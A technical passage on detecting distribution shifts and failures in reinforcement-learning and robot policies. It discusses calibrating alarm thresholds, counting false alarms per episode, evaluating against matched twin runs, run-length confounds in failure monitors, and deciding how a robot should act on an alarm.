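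Any choice of quantile still requires an assumption about which transitions a fault will produce. A detector that passes 95% of normal transitions would never raise an alarm for a fault that produced only transitions from that 95%. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that learning to detect OOD data is impossible in some scenarios, though they add that the conditions of some of these theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) concludes that uniform learnability, which in learning theory requires one amount of data to be enough for every possible distribution, may be out of reach. It also concludes that a weaker, non-uniform kind is often possible, which may help explain why detectors work in practice.

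A developer who can simulate a particular fault can get a detection guarantee for it by calibrating on errors from that fault and using the δ-quantile, with the usual finite-sample correction. For COTD, the developer would record the smallest of the five errors in each simulated case and set the threshold so that at most 5% of these values fall below it. If real cases of the fault were exchangeable with the simulated ones, COTD would catch at least 95% of them on average. The developer could then use the normal data to estimate how many false alarms that threshold causes. The guarantee would not cover a different fault or a weaker version of the same one.

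### From false alarms per step to false alarms per episode

A threshold that flags 1% of normal steps sounds strict. Over 500 independent steps, however, the chance of no false alarm at all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so 99.3% of normal episodes would contain at least one. To keep the figure at 5% of episodes, the rate per step has to be

1 − 0.95^(1/500) ≈ 0.0001,

or about 0.01%.

Published comparisons often use much looser thresholds. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores for almost all of their fifteen detectors, so these detectors flagged about 5% of normal steps. Their episodes last 500 or 1,000 steps, so a normal episode contains an average of 25 or 50 flagged steps. Flagged steps cluster because neighbouring scores are similar, but even if a score changed only once every 20 steps, 72% of the 500-step episodes and 92% of the 1,000-step episodes would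 include a false alarm.

Developers can solve this problem by calibrating on whole episodes. They record the highest score in each normal episode and apply the conformal method to those maxima. Episodes that start from independent resets are exchangeable even though the steps within them are not, so the calculation needs no assumption about how alarms cluster. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the chance of a false alarm at any point in a normal run, for robots that learn by imitation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) has a similar bound. Both apply only to successful runs that come from the same distribution as the calibration runs and are no longer than the maximum length the calibration allows for.

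This approach needs many more runs, because each episode now supplies only one number. A bound of 5% per episode requires at least 19 normal episodes, and 1% requires 99. With fewer episodes, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so no finite threshold is valid. Römer and colleagues used ten successful runs for each of their two real-robot tasks and averaged the results over target rates from 1% to 10%, but ten runs can't support a bound below 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers also trained one of their scores on the same runs, and they acknowledge that the proof strictly requires separate data. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the finite-sample correction, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

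A false alarm rate of 5% per episode may be far too high for a machine that runs all day. The walking robot's episodes last eight seconds, so its detector would raise a false alarm every 160 seconds on average. One false alarm a day means one in 10,800 episodes, and the conformal recipe would need 10,799 normal episodes, or about 24 hours of walking, to set a threshold for that rate. A developer could use less data by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extrapolating, but the threshold would then depend on the curve being right beyond the data. For a machine that runs without resets, the average time between false alarms is a more natural target than a rate per episode, and engineers usually calibrate a cumulative sum this way.

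A constant threshold has another drawback, since it has to be above the highest normal peak even if that peak always occurs at the same moment, such as the start of a run. *SAFE* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead use a threshold that changes over the run. In the latter it is

ζ_t = μ_t + h·σ_t,

where μ_t is the average normal score at step t and σ_t allows the margin to vary. The constant h comes from the largest scaled deviation in each of a second set of normal episodes, so the bound still covers the whole episode. For the walker, the threshold would be higher while the robot gets up to speed. It would help less later on, because strides in different runs drift out of step, and step 600 may be a foot strike in one run and mid-swing in another.

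Setting a separate quantile at each step is simpler, but it brings back the original problem, because a run then has many chances to cross its threshold. Römer and colleagues compared this with a constant threshold based on episode maxima. Switching from separate quantiles to the constant threshold raised the share of successful runs their detector correctly passed from 65% to 87%, but lowered the share of failures it caught from 91% to 59%.

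### The mean or the maximum of normal errors

Haider and colleagues used simpler thresholds for PEDM. They held back five of their 50 normal episodes and tried the mean score in those episodes, the maximum score, and 1.5 times the maximum as thresholds. The table gives F1 scores averaged over severe changes.

| Threshold | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean normal score | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
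| Maximum normal score | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 times the maximum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The maximum works best in every task except HalfCheetah, where it does much worse than the mean. Haider and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's longer episodes, which last 1,000 steps. Five episodes therefore contain 5,000 scores, compared with 750 to 1,000 in the other tasks. More scores mean more chance peaks, and the highest peak sets the threshold. Haider and colleagues describe their thresholds as only a first step, with considerable shortcomings.

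The maximum looks less strict as a threshold when false alarms are counted per episode. If five old normal episodes and a new one are exchangeable, each of the six is equally likely to contain the highest score. The new episode therefore has a 1/6 chance, or 17%, of exceeding the old maximum, however long the episodes are. By that measure, the HalfCheetah threshold is still too loose for many uses.

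F1 makes the maximum look too strict as a threshold because F1 counts individual steps. About half of all steps in these tests are shifted, so a constant alarm would get an F1 of about 0.67. That is better than using the maximum on HalfCheetah or the mean on CartPole. If false alarms are negligible, an F1 of 0.60 means catching about 43% of shifted steps. That could be enough for a lasting fault, because a detector that catches 43% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after two or three steps on average. The published F1 scores average over five kinds of change, so they might also hide one that PEDM almost never detects with the maximum as the threshold.

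The mean score is unusable as the threshold for an alarm that stops a robot, because it would flag half of all normal steps if the scores were symmetric around it and about 37% if they followed an exponential distribution. The maximum is the better starting point, even on HalfCheetah, if the developer collects more than five episodes. Setting the threshold at 1.5 times the maximum lowers F1 by only 0.01 or 0.02 in the other three tasks, but no theorem gives the resulting false-alarm rate.

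### Running separate detectors

A developer who runs one detector for unfamiliar states and another for changed dynamics has to decide how to combine them. In the cart example, the alarm has to go off when either detector is triggered, because a starting position far from the mark raises only the distance score and a reversed coefficient raises only the prediction error. A rule that required both signals would miss both changes.

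If two detectors each raise a false alarm in 5% of normal episodes, an either-or rule can raise one in up to 10% of them, or in 9.75% if the detectors are independent. Lowering each detector's false alarm rate to 2.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 5%, however their scores are related. But each detector then needs at least 39 calibration episodes instead of 19, and its higher threshold means it will miss some changes it would have caught at the 5% rate.

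Römer and colleagues measured both rules on their robots. One of their scores responds to unfamiliar camera images, and the other measures how widely the policy's proposed actions vary. With thresholds based on episode maxima, the two rules gave these results:

| Rule | Failures caught | Successful runs passed | Average time of detection, as a share of the maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores must exceed their thresholds | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
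| Either score is enough | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |

The either-or rule interrupted 57% of successful runs, far more than even double the target rates of 1% to 10%. This doesn't contradict the bound, because many of those runs took place under altered conditions, such as blocks of a new size, that the policy could still handle. Römer and colleagues wanted to predict failure, so they counted alarms in those runs as false. An operator who wanted alerts about any change would count many of them as correct. Requiring both scores to cross their thresholds before raising an alarm suits failure prediction, since a strange image is harmless if the policy still acts consistently.

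Another option is to average the two scores. Mittag and colleagues did this with equal weights for a transition score and a score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. The average AUROC was practically unchanged, at 0.957 compared with 0.958 for the transition score alone, and alarms came about five steps later. However, the tests did not include the case the extra score was meant to detect, where the agent is in an unfamiliar state but every transition is normal. The four anomalies in the main comparison were noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator.

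Whether to average depends on how many scores a change affects. Suppose two independent scores each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer allows false alarms on 1% of steps. If a change raises one score by 3, that score alone would catch 75% of the changed steps. Raising an alarm when either score crosses its own threshold, with a 0.5% false alarm rate for each, catches 67%. Averaging the scores catches only 42%, because the unaffected score makes the increase in the average smaller. If the change raises both scores by 3, averaging catches 97% and separate thresholds catch 89%. Averaging therefore suits scores that tend to rise together, such as the errors of several similar models, while separate thresholds are better for changes that appear in only one score. With separate thresholds, the operator can also see which detector raised the alarm.

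The developer can divide the 5% allowance unequally. If simulator tests show that the policy usually recovers from unfamiliar states but falls when a motor weakens, the developer could allot 4% to the dynamics detector and 1% to the state detector. The state detector would then need at least 99 normal episodes for calibration.

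## Testing a detector without fooling oneself

A calibrated threshold limits false alarms, but only a test can show how many changes the detector catches. The conflicting CartPole scores for PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models, suggest that the result depends heavily on how the test is designed. A badly designed test can give a detector a high score for detecting a change that never happened.

### The test, step by step

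The developer first freezes the policy. A policy that kept learning would visit new states, and the detector's scores would rise for that reason alone.

The developer then runs the frozen policy in the unchanged environment and divides the episodes into separate sets. In their November 2026 comparison of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues used 30 episodes to fit each detector, 20 to record how its normal score varies over an episode, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for the test. Each set had its own random seeds. The developer has to keep each episode within a single set because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a test on a large robot policy, makes the same point and adds that confidence intervals should come from resampling whole episodes. It also warns against reusing the calibration runs to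 estimate false alarms. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores in those runs, about 5% of their steps exceed it by construction, whatever the false-alarm rate on new runs.

Next, the developer introduces one kind of change at a known step and repeats the test with the change at several strengths. Motor and physics faults have to occur while the robot is running, because the policy's response to them affects every later state. For sensor faults, the developer can instead edit the recorded readings afterwards. This is simpler and gives every detector identical data, but the policy never reacts to the false readings, so the recording leaves out effects such as the stumbling that a noisy knee sensor would probably cause.

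The developer should pair each altered run with an unaltered run that uses the same random seed. The detector scores both, and the developer compares the altered run's scores after the change with the unaltered run's scores at the same timesteps.

### Why the twin matters

Without a twin run, a detector can be tested by comparing its scores before and after the change, but this fails if scores drift during a normal run. For example, a useless detector that scores each step by the number of steps since the start gets a perfect AUROC of 1 on any run, changed or not, because every later step scores higher than every earlier one. Its scores are identical in a twin run, so its AUROC in the matched comparison is 0.5.

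Real detectors behave partly like this clock. In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on LunarLander, the simulated lunar lander. As a check, they took unaltered runs and labelled everything after step 166 as changed. A detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar stretches of a run move apart, separated the two parts with an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM scored 0.675 on the same check. This is probably because a landing has phases, and a descending craft produces different scores from one touching the ground.

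Averaged over nine real changes, the Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.901 when the researchers compared late steps with early ones. When they used twins instead, its AUROC fell to 0.539, close to guessing, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. A density detector's score tended to fall during normal runs (its AUROC was 0.376 when nothing had changed), so comparing late steps with early ones would underrate it.

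Subtracting the drift afterwards is a poor substitute for a twin. Mittag and colleagues also calculate an adjusted AUROC by subtracting the AUROC on clean runs from the raw AUROC and adding 0.5, but they treat it only as a diagnostic. For the averages above, it would be 0.589 for the Lyapunov detector and 0.760 for PEDM. The PEDM figure is much too low, because a detector can respond to a change and drift at the same time.

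The matched AUROC doesn't give a detector false credit for drift, but drift still adds noise to it. The published calculation pools all the altered scores and all the twin's scores separately, so it still compares an altered step 200 with a clean step 480. Suppose a detector's score rises by 1 at every step, and a change adds 20 to it. Each altered step then scores higher than its counterpart in the twin, but the pooled AUROC over 334 steps is only 0.56. A developer can avoid this by first subtracting the usual score for each timestep, or by reporting how often altered steps score higher than their counterparts.

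A twin also stops matching exactly once a fault affects the robot's movement. If scaled movements bring the lander down early, the comparison at step 300 may pair a craft on the ground with one still in the air. Mittag and colleagues include such consequences deliberately. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold partly because changed conditions can alter how fast a robot works, which makes matching by timestep unreliable. Matching runs by task stage as well as by time would show how much of the score comes from runs being early or late.

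### Eight detectors and nine changes

The July test, OOD-RL-Bench, used a single trained policy, 30 clean runs for fitting and 20 altered runs for each change. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and the change began at step 166. The table shows the detector with the highest matched AUROC for each change. The next column gives the share of the twin's steps that this detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of altered steps. The delay uses a different threshold, set for each detector from clean data. A run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the time remaining after the change.

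| Change | Best detector | AUROC | Clean steps flagged | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the readings | Window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Window features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Readings displaced and more spread out | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Engine repeats an old command | Density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
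| Every movement scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Scaling that builds up over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
| Readings up to ten steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Movement scaled only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

No detector is best for every kind of change. Density estimation works well when the readings leave their usual range, and PEDM works best when the same command has a different effect. Window features, which summarise the last few readings, work best for noisy, missing and shuffled readings.

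However, the density detector's 0.997 comes from edited records. The researchers shifted the readings after the run, so no lander flew through an unfamiliar position. This is an observation shift as defined here. None of the nine changes puts the agent in an unfamiliar state while leaving its sensors, engines and physics unchanged.

The engine fault comes closer, because a repeated command soon carries the craft to places it never visited in training. This explains why a detector that ignores actions does best, though Mittag and colleagues caution that the result measures the consequences of the fault and doesn't identify the engine as the cause. The false-positive rate is 51% despite an AUROC of 0.919 because the craft is still in familiar positions just after the fault begins. A threshold that catches 95% of altered steps has to catch many of these early ones, so it also flags normal steps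 in similar positions.

Every detector scores poorly in the last row, possibly in part because of the labels. The test labels all steps after the change as altered, although the physics differs only when the main engine fires. Suppose the engine fires in a share p of those steps, and a detector ranks these above every clean step but can't tell the rest from clean ones. Its AUROC is then p + 0.5(1 − p). If p is 27%, that gives 0.635, almost exactly PEDM's score. The real p may be different, and the altered movements also affect later states, so this doesn't prove that PEDM found the affected steps. Scoring steps with and without the main engine separately would show whether it did.

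### A good ranking and a late alarm

PEDM had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, and the longest average delay, 272 of the 334 steps. When movement changed only for the main engine, it raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

These results are compatible because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose the lander's prediction errors are usually below 0.05, with a single peak of 0.50 at touchdown. If a fault raises the errors to between 0.10 and 0.30, the altered steps score higher than almost every clean step, so the AUROC is close to 1. But a threshold at the highest clean error, 0.50, would never trigger an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold this way, at the maximum score in held-out clean runs, but set most of the other detectors' thresholds at a high percentile.

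In the November comparison, PEDM's threshold was the 95th percentile and its average delay was 12.5 steps. The threshold may not explain the whole improvement, because the changes and environments also differed. The shorter delay came with false alarms on 4.9% of clean steps. At that rate, random alarms would take about 20 steps on average to produce the first one, so part of the speed may come from false alarms.

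The fastest detector can be one that hardly responds to the change. On delayed readings, window features raised the alarm after 73 steps on average, sooner than any other detector in the July test, but their AUROC was 0.533. On the main-engine change, a cumulative sum was fastest at 146 steps, with an AUROC of 0.470, which is worse than guessing. Most of these alarms were probably false and happened to come after the change. Developers can check for this by also timing the first alarm after step 166 in the twin, the unchanged run. If it comes about as soon there as in the changed run, the delay doesn't measure detection.

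For scaled movements, an operator might reasonably prefer window features to PEDM. Window features had a slightly lower AUROC (0.899 against 0.927), but their average delay was 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM. A fair comparison would set both detectors' thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate per episode.

### Choosing the strengths before running the detectors

A researcher can make almost any detector look good by choosing strengths of change at which it works and other detectors don't. For the November comparison, Mittag and colleagues therefore chose the strengths without running any detectors. They applied each change to a pilot policy over a range of settings and measured how much it altered the data, for example by the distance between the altered states and the twin's. They picked five settings that produced about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the change's largest possible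 effect.

This procedure excluded any change whose effect fell significantly as the setting increased. Delayed readings failed for that reason in four of the six environments. One possible explanation is that a gait repeats, so a reading exactly one stride late looks almost the same as one that is on time. Scaled movements failed on all three simulated legged robots because the stronger settings made the simulation numerically unstable.

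Of the 54 combinations of environment and change, 39 passed, but only four kinds of change passed in all six environments. The researchers had planned to require at least six such kinds, but lowered the minimum to four after this screening and before running any detectors. Severity levels can be compared only within one kind of change. For example, noise at 60% of the greatest possible effect may not be as severe as an actuator fault at 60%.

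They also trained ten policies for each environment and repeated the whole procedure for every policy, without discarding any for poor performance. The July test had 20 runs per change, which gives 6,680 scores after the change, but all of these scores depend on one policy and one set of fitted detectors. Treating them as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty.

### Six environments and fifteen detectors

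The November comparison introduced Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), which uses two models of the dynamics. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state and the action to the current state. ACTI takes the difference between their log-likelihoods,

i = log q_f(s'|s,a) − log q_r(s|s',a).

It measures how far i is from its average in clean runs at the same timestep, divides by the usual spread at that timestep, and averages the result over 20 steps.

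The backward model is meant to cancel out the difficulty of predicting normal events. Suppose a normal foot strike lowers the forward log-likelihood by 6 and the backward one by 5. The difference between them changes by only 1, so the foot strike is unlikely to trigger an alarm. A fault that lowers the forward value by 6 but the backward one by only 1 changes the difference by 5.

ACTI had the highest average matched AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER, which scores windows of readings. ACTI's lead was greatest for the weakest changes, at 0.923 against PEDM's 0.827. The backward model didn't contribute to this lead. ACTI-Forward, a version with only the forward model, had an AUROC 0.002 higher, which is within chance, and raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward. They suggest that comparing each score with the usual value for its timestep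 may already remove part of the ordinary difficulty.

Without this control, they would have credited the lead to time reversal. At the middle strength, averaging over 20 steps instead of scoring one step at a time raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040, and comparing each score with the usual value for its timestep raised it by 0.009. The gain from averaging is about as large as ACTI's lead over PEDM, which scores single steps. Testing PEDM with the same averaging would show how much of the lead comes from ACTI's model.

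Using twins also corrected an overestimate of how much including the action helps. In an early pilot with one policy and no twins, including it appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09, but with ten policies and matched times, the gain was 0.010. When the researchers labelled the late part of clean runs as changed, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, distinguished it from the early part.

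Mittag and colleagues ran several easy checks on the test itself that other developers could copy. A change of zero strength must reproduce the clean run exactly, and shuffling the actions must not change a state-only detector's scores. They also swapped the altered and clean scores in random 25-step blocks, 1,000 times. If a detector's real AUROC is no higher than the values from these swaps, its apparent success could be chance. All fifteen detectors passed.

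### Which changes the main comparison leaves out

The figures of 0.958 and 0.917 are averages over only four changes: a stuck actuator and three edits to recorded readings. The ranking therefore mainly reflects how well the detectors catch sensor faults, and it is a poor basis for choosing one to detect a slippery floor.

The researchers report separately on the changes that passed in only some environments. The table lists matched AUROCs for five of these changes, averaged over all five strengths.

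| Change | ACTI | PEDM | Window features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, every movement scaled | 0.805 | 0.790 | 0.723 |
| LunarLander, scaling builds up | 0.724 | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| Acrobot, scaling for one action | 0.630 | 0.622 | 0.490 |
| Breakout, scaling builds up | 0.808 | 0.667 | 0.847 |
| Breakout, scaling for one action | 0.894 | 0.600 | 0.586 |

ACTI and PEDM perform almost equally well on LunarLander and Acrobot, where the fault alters the simulated movement. ACTI does much better than PEDM on Breakout, where the researchers altered the observations but not the game itself. There is no result for scaled movements on a legged robot.

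PEDM scored 0.790 for scaled movements on LunarLander in November, compared with 0.927 in July. The July score was for a strong change, with movements 120% larger than normal. The average July score over the five strengths tested is 0.791. The November settings may have differed, but the close match suggests that the two tests don't conflict. The July results also show how much a single reported score depends on the strength of the change.

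Neither comparison tests unfamiliar states on their own. A simulator could test them by moving the lander at step 166 to a position that training never covered, while keeping the engines and physics normal. The twin would continue without the move, and the test would leave out the transition in which the lander jumps. A detector of unfamiliar states should raise an alarm, while a dynamics detector should raise none wherever its model is still accurate. Repeating the test with a weakened engine would show whether the dynamics detector can find a real fault in the same place.

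### When the length of a run gives away the answer

Many tests since 2025 have used vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are large robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies mostly learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. Their monitors are usually designed to predict whether the robot will fail at its task, which differs from detecting a changed environment because a policy can cope with a change or fail without one.

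Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that the length of a run can reveal whether it failed in such tests. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, a successful run stops when the robot completes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit. Their policy planned its next movements a median of 13 times in successful runs and 28 times in failed ones. The number of plans alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000.

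Any monitor that scores a run by its highest value benefits from this, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high value. The table shows the AUROCs of four monitors on the same 500 runs, scored first on the whole run and then on only the first five plans, which every run reached.

| What the monitor measures | Whole run | First five plans |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between rewordings of the instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 |
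| Disagreement between altered camera images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Disagreement after adding noise inside the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Difference between successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 |

With run length controlled, none of the results differs reliably from guessing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test could easily have missed a moderately useful monitor, because only 14 of the 500 runs failed. They therefore also tested a harder version with an extra mug in the scene, where 51 runs failed.

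For that version, they used a method from survival analysis. At each plan, they compared only the runs that were still going, so a run's length could not reveal its outcome. Disagreement between rewordings scored about 0.60 to 0.62 over the first seven plans, while the other monitors were at chance. By about the twelfth plan, network noise and the difference between successive plans scored higher, at 0.70 to 0.79. These later figures are harder to interpret because many of the successful runs had already ended and the remaining ones were unusually slow.

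Episode length can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A walking robot's episode ends when it falls, so failed runs are shorter and have fewer chances to produce a high score. Comparing only runs that are still going corrects the bias in both cases.

### When nobody knows the moment of failure

Researchers choose the step at which a simulated fault begins, but a robot's failure at a task often has no clear start. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that breaks a policy's internal activity into named features, such as "gripper near the bowl", and raises an alarm when their pattern departs from that of successful runs. They had to define the start of a failure by rule. They used either the last time the robot dropped the object or the step by which a fixed share of successful runs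 had reached the stage that the failed run never reached, whichever came first.

In simulation, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.991 on π0.5, a widely used VLA model, and the researchers also tried it on a physical robot. Because of the dating rule, examples of failure tend to come late in a run, so elapsed time alone may separate some of them from normal steps. A monitor trained with such labels therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that uses only elapsed time.

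*FailureSpot* (2026) reports separate AUROCs for whole runs and for individual moments, which makes it harder for a monitor to score well by recognising failures only after they are obvious. It also compares alarm times with labelled failure times. At the setting with the highest accuracy, the average alarm came before the average failure. Many alarms can still be late even when the average is early, so developers should also count how many failures had an alarm before them.

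*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) counts a detection as early only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. It averages the share of failures detected early over false-positive rates from 0 to 40%. These scores can't be compared with ordinary AUROCs, because random guessing would score at most 0.2 instead of 0.5. The 40% limit is also generous, since few operators would accept interruptions in two of every five successful runs.

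The same paper gives failure times for a physical robot running GR00T, another VLA model. Runs in which the robot got stuck or made no progress failed after 3.8 seconds on average, and runs in which it knocked an object out of place failed after 4.9 seconds. In simulation, the averages ranged from about 9 to 16 seconds. A monitor that needs five seconds of data could therefore seem fast enough in simulation but be too slow to catch many failures on the physical robot.

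### Changing the floor under a real robot

Normal scores also drift in physical tests. Römer and colleagues found that their scores varied considerably during successful runs and were often lowest at the start. Such drift could make the results of a hardware test misleading, as it did in the LunarLander test.

None of these robot tests measures how quickly a detector responds to a change in friction or load. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) shows that researchers can make such changes safely enough to repeat them. In its tests, a legged robot either carried 15 kilograms or walked on a plastic sheet coated with oil. The original policy failed all five trials in each condition. After the researchers adapted it with about 30 minutes of real data per task, it succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. They were testing adaptation and did not run a detector.

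An oiled sheet would also suit a detector test, because a camera can record when a foot first touches it. A hardware run can't be repeated exactly without the oil, but the developer can compare each oiled run with many dry runs at the same point on the track. Alternating oiled and dry runs would keep battery drain or motor warming from coinciding with the oil, so the detector couldn't use those changes to tell the runs apart.

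Five trials would be too few to estimate a detection rate. Even if the detector raised an alarm in all five, a true rate as low as 55% would still be plausible, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%. To claim a rate of at least 90% with about 95% confidence, the developer would need alarms in 29 out of 29 trials. The policy failed every trial on oil, so the test should also include milder surfaces that the policy can usually cross, where an early alarm would be harder to raise and more useful.

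## Acting on an alarm

An alarm means that conditions differ from those in training, but the difference isn't always dangerous. A walking robot may cross an unfamiliar carpet without trouble but fall on spilled oil. Stopping the robot on the carpet wastes time, and a late or clumsy stop on the oil may not prevent the fall. So developers must decide in advance what each alarm should trigger.

### Unfamiliar conditions and harmful ones

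*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if it raises a model's average loss above its normal level by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the walking robot normally falls in 1% of runs and its operator will tolerate 3%. Moving it to a carpet where it falls in 2% of runs is a harmless shift, but an oily floor where it falls in half of them is harmful. Applying this definition requires a record of falls, but an operator would like a warning before the robot first falls.

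Scores that measure only unfamiliarity can be a poor guide to whether accuracy has dropped much. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines models for tabular data on four datasets where accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. Standard shift detectors still separated the new data from the old with AUROCs of 0.9 or more.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, found a similar gap in reinforcement learning between detecting altered conditions and predicting the damage they do. Zhang's policy runs a local electricity network by setting generators, batteries and transformers, and the tests altered demand, solar output, prices and sensor readings. Four standard detectors recognised the altered episodes with AUROCs of 0.967 to 0.977, but their scores were only weakly related to how much less reward the policy earned than a reference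 controller. The rank correlation was between −0.16 and −0.22, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

The agent's epistemic uncertainty about its future reward detected the changes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.986, and correlated with the lost reward at 0.61, so it is a better trigger for this controller. But the tests didn't change the network's own physics, so they don't show that this uncertainty would track the harm from a failing component.

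Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "in-distribution" as a synonym for "safe". In their example, a robot trained under white ceilings should work normally under black ones, but a neural network may become very uncertain there. An ideal detector would ignore such irrelevant features. They also caution that developers make their safety argument for a particular operating domain, so a robot that appears to cope outside it may not continue to.

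### Several definitions of an unknown event

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) study how the definition of an unknown event affects safety. They distinguish three causes of such events: the environment changed after training, the agent explored too little of the environment during training, or the agent failed to learn from what it encountered. Developers could in principle find the last two before deployment, so the paper concentrates on changed environments.

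The strictest definition treats anything the agent did not encounter directly in training as unknown. It supports strong guarantees but does not allow for generalisation. A robot with continuous sensor readings would raise an alarm at nearly every step, because its readings almost never repeat exactly. Haider and colleagues therefore list seven looser definitions, each based on a different kind of similarity to training.

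| Basis of similarity | What the developer compares | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | Distance between state vectors | Ignores how one state leads to the next |
| Trajectories | Distance between whole sequences | A familiar path that has moved sideways can look stranger than a nearby path of a different shape |
| Process | The decision process, in practice often through a learned dynamics model | A run rarely reveals the whole process |
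| Context | Properties such as friction | The process has technically changed even if it works in the same way |
| Meaning | For images, the objects instead of the pixels | No universal measure exists |
| Reward or value | Expected future reward | The reward is usually unavailable in deployment |
| Task | What the agent has to achieve | Picking up boxes and throwing them lead to different states in the same environment |

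### The same alarms, judged in two ways

The experiments used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. Under training conditions, the policy succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. Haider and colleagues then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes to those conditions. They counted an episode as safety-critical if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

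They also tested a fallback that freezes the arm. For each episode with a drop, they replayed the run repeatedly, freezing the arm earlier each time, until the drop no longer happened.

| Change | Successful episodes | Episodes with a drop | Drops that freezing could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
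| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box slides at 0.25 metres a second | 44 | 68 | 27 |

Success and safety are different measures here. With the heavy box, the arm failed in 18 episodes but dropped the box in 30, so at least 12 episodes succeeded despite a dangerous drop.

The paper compares three detectors: a nearest-neighbour search over single states, a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead, and PEDM, the ensemble of one-step dynamics models. In one evaluation, which labels every step in a changed environment as OOD, the detectors perform almost equally, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

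Another evaluation tested whether the alarm came early enough for freezing the arm to prevent the drop. On average, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps (0.4 to 0.8 seconds at 25 steps a second) before the drop, depending on the change. The alarm threshold was the 99th percentile of normal scores.

| Change | Timely alarms: nearest neighbours | Timely alarms: recurrent network | Timely alarms: PEDM | PEDM alarms in episodes without a drop |
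|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 83% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Heavy box | 10% | 13% | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere | 58% | 69% | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 92% | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Sliding box | 18% | 32% | 29% | 100% |

The detectors now look quite different, although their AUROCs for the heavy box were between 0.76 and 0.78. A box near the edge is visible from the start, so a search over states finds it in time. Extra weight has no effect until the arm touches the box, and PEDM, which measures the effect of each action, detects it far more often.

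The last column shows how much the false-alarm rate depends on the definition. Haider and colleagues count these alarms as false because there was no drop to prevent. But the rates match episodes from the changed environments alone, so the box was different in all of them, and the first evaluation would count the same alarms as correct. Some of the alarms probably come from the threshold, which flags 1% of normal steps. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is overly sensitive but not very specific to danger.

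The results for the sliding box reflect the limits of the fallback more than those of the detectors. Freezing the arm does not stop a box that is already moving, and it could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops. The published rates appear to be shares of all 68. If so, even a perfect detector would have scored 40%, and PEDM's 29% corresponds to 20 drops, or about three-quarters of those that freezing could have prevented. A controller that blocked or caught the box might prevent more drops than a better detector would.

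### From the operating domain to the fallback

Haider and colleagues propose five steps for deploying a detector: define the operating domain, work out what could be unknown, choose a detector, set its threshold, and choose a fallback policy.

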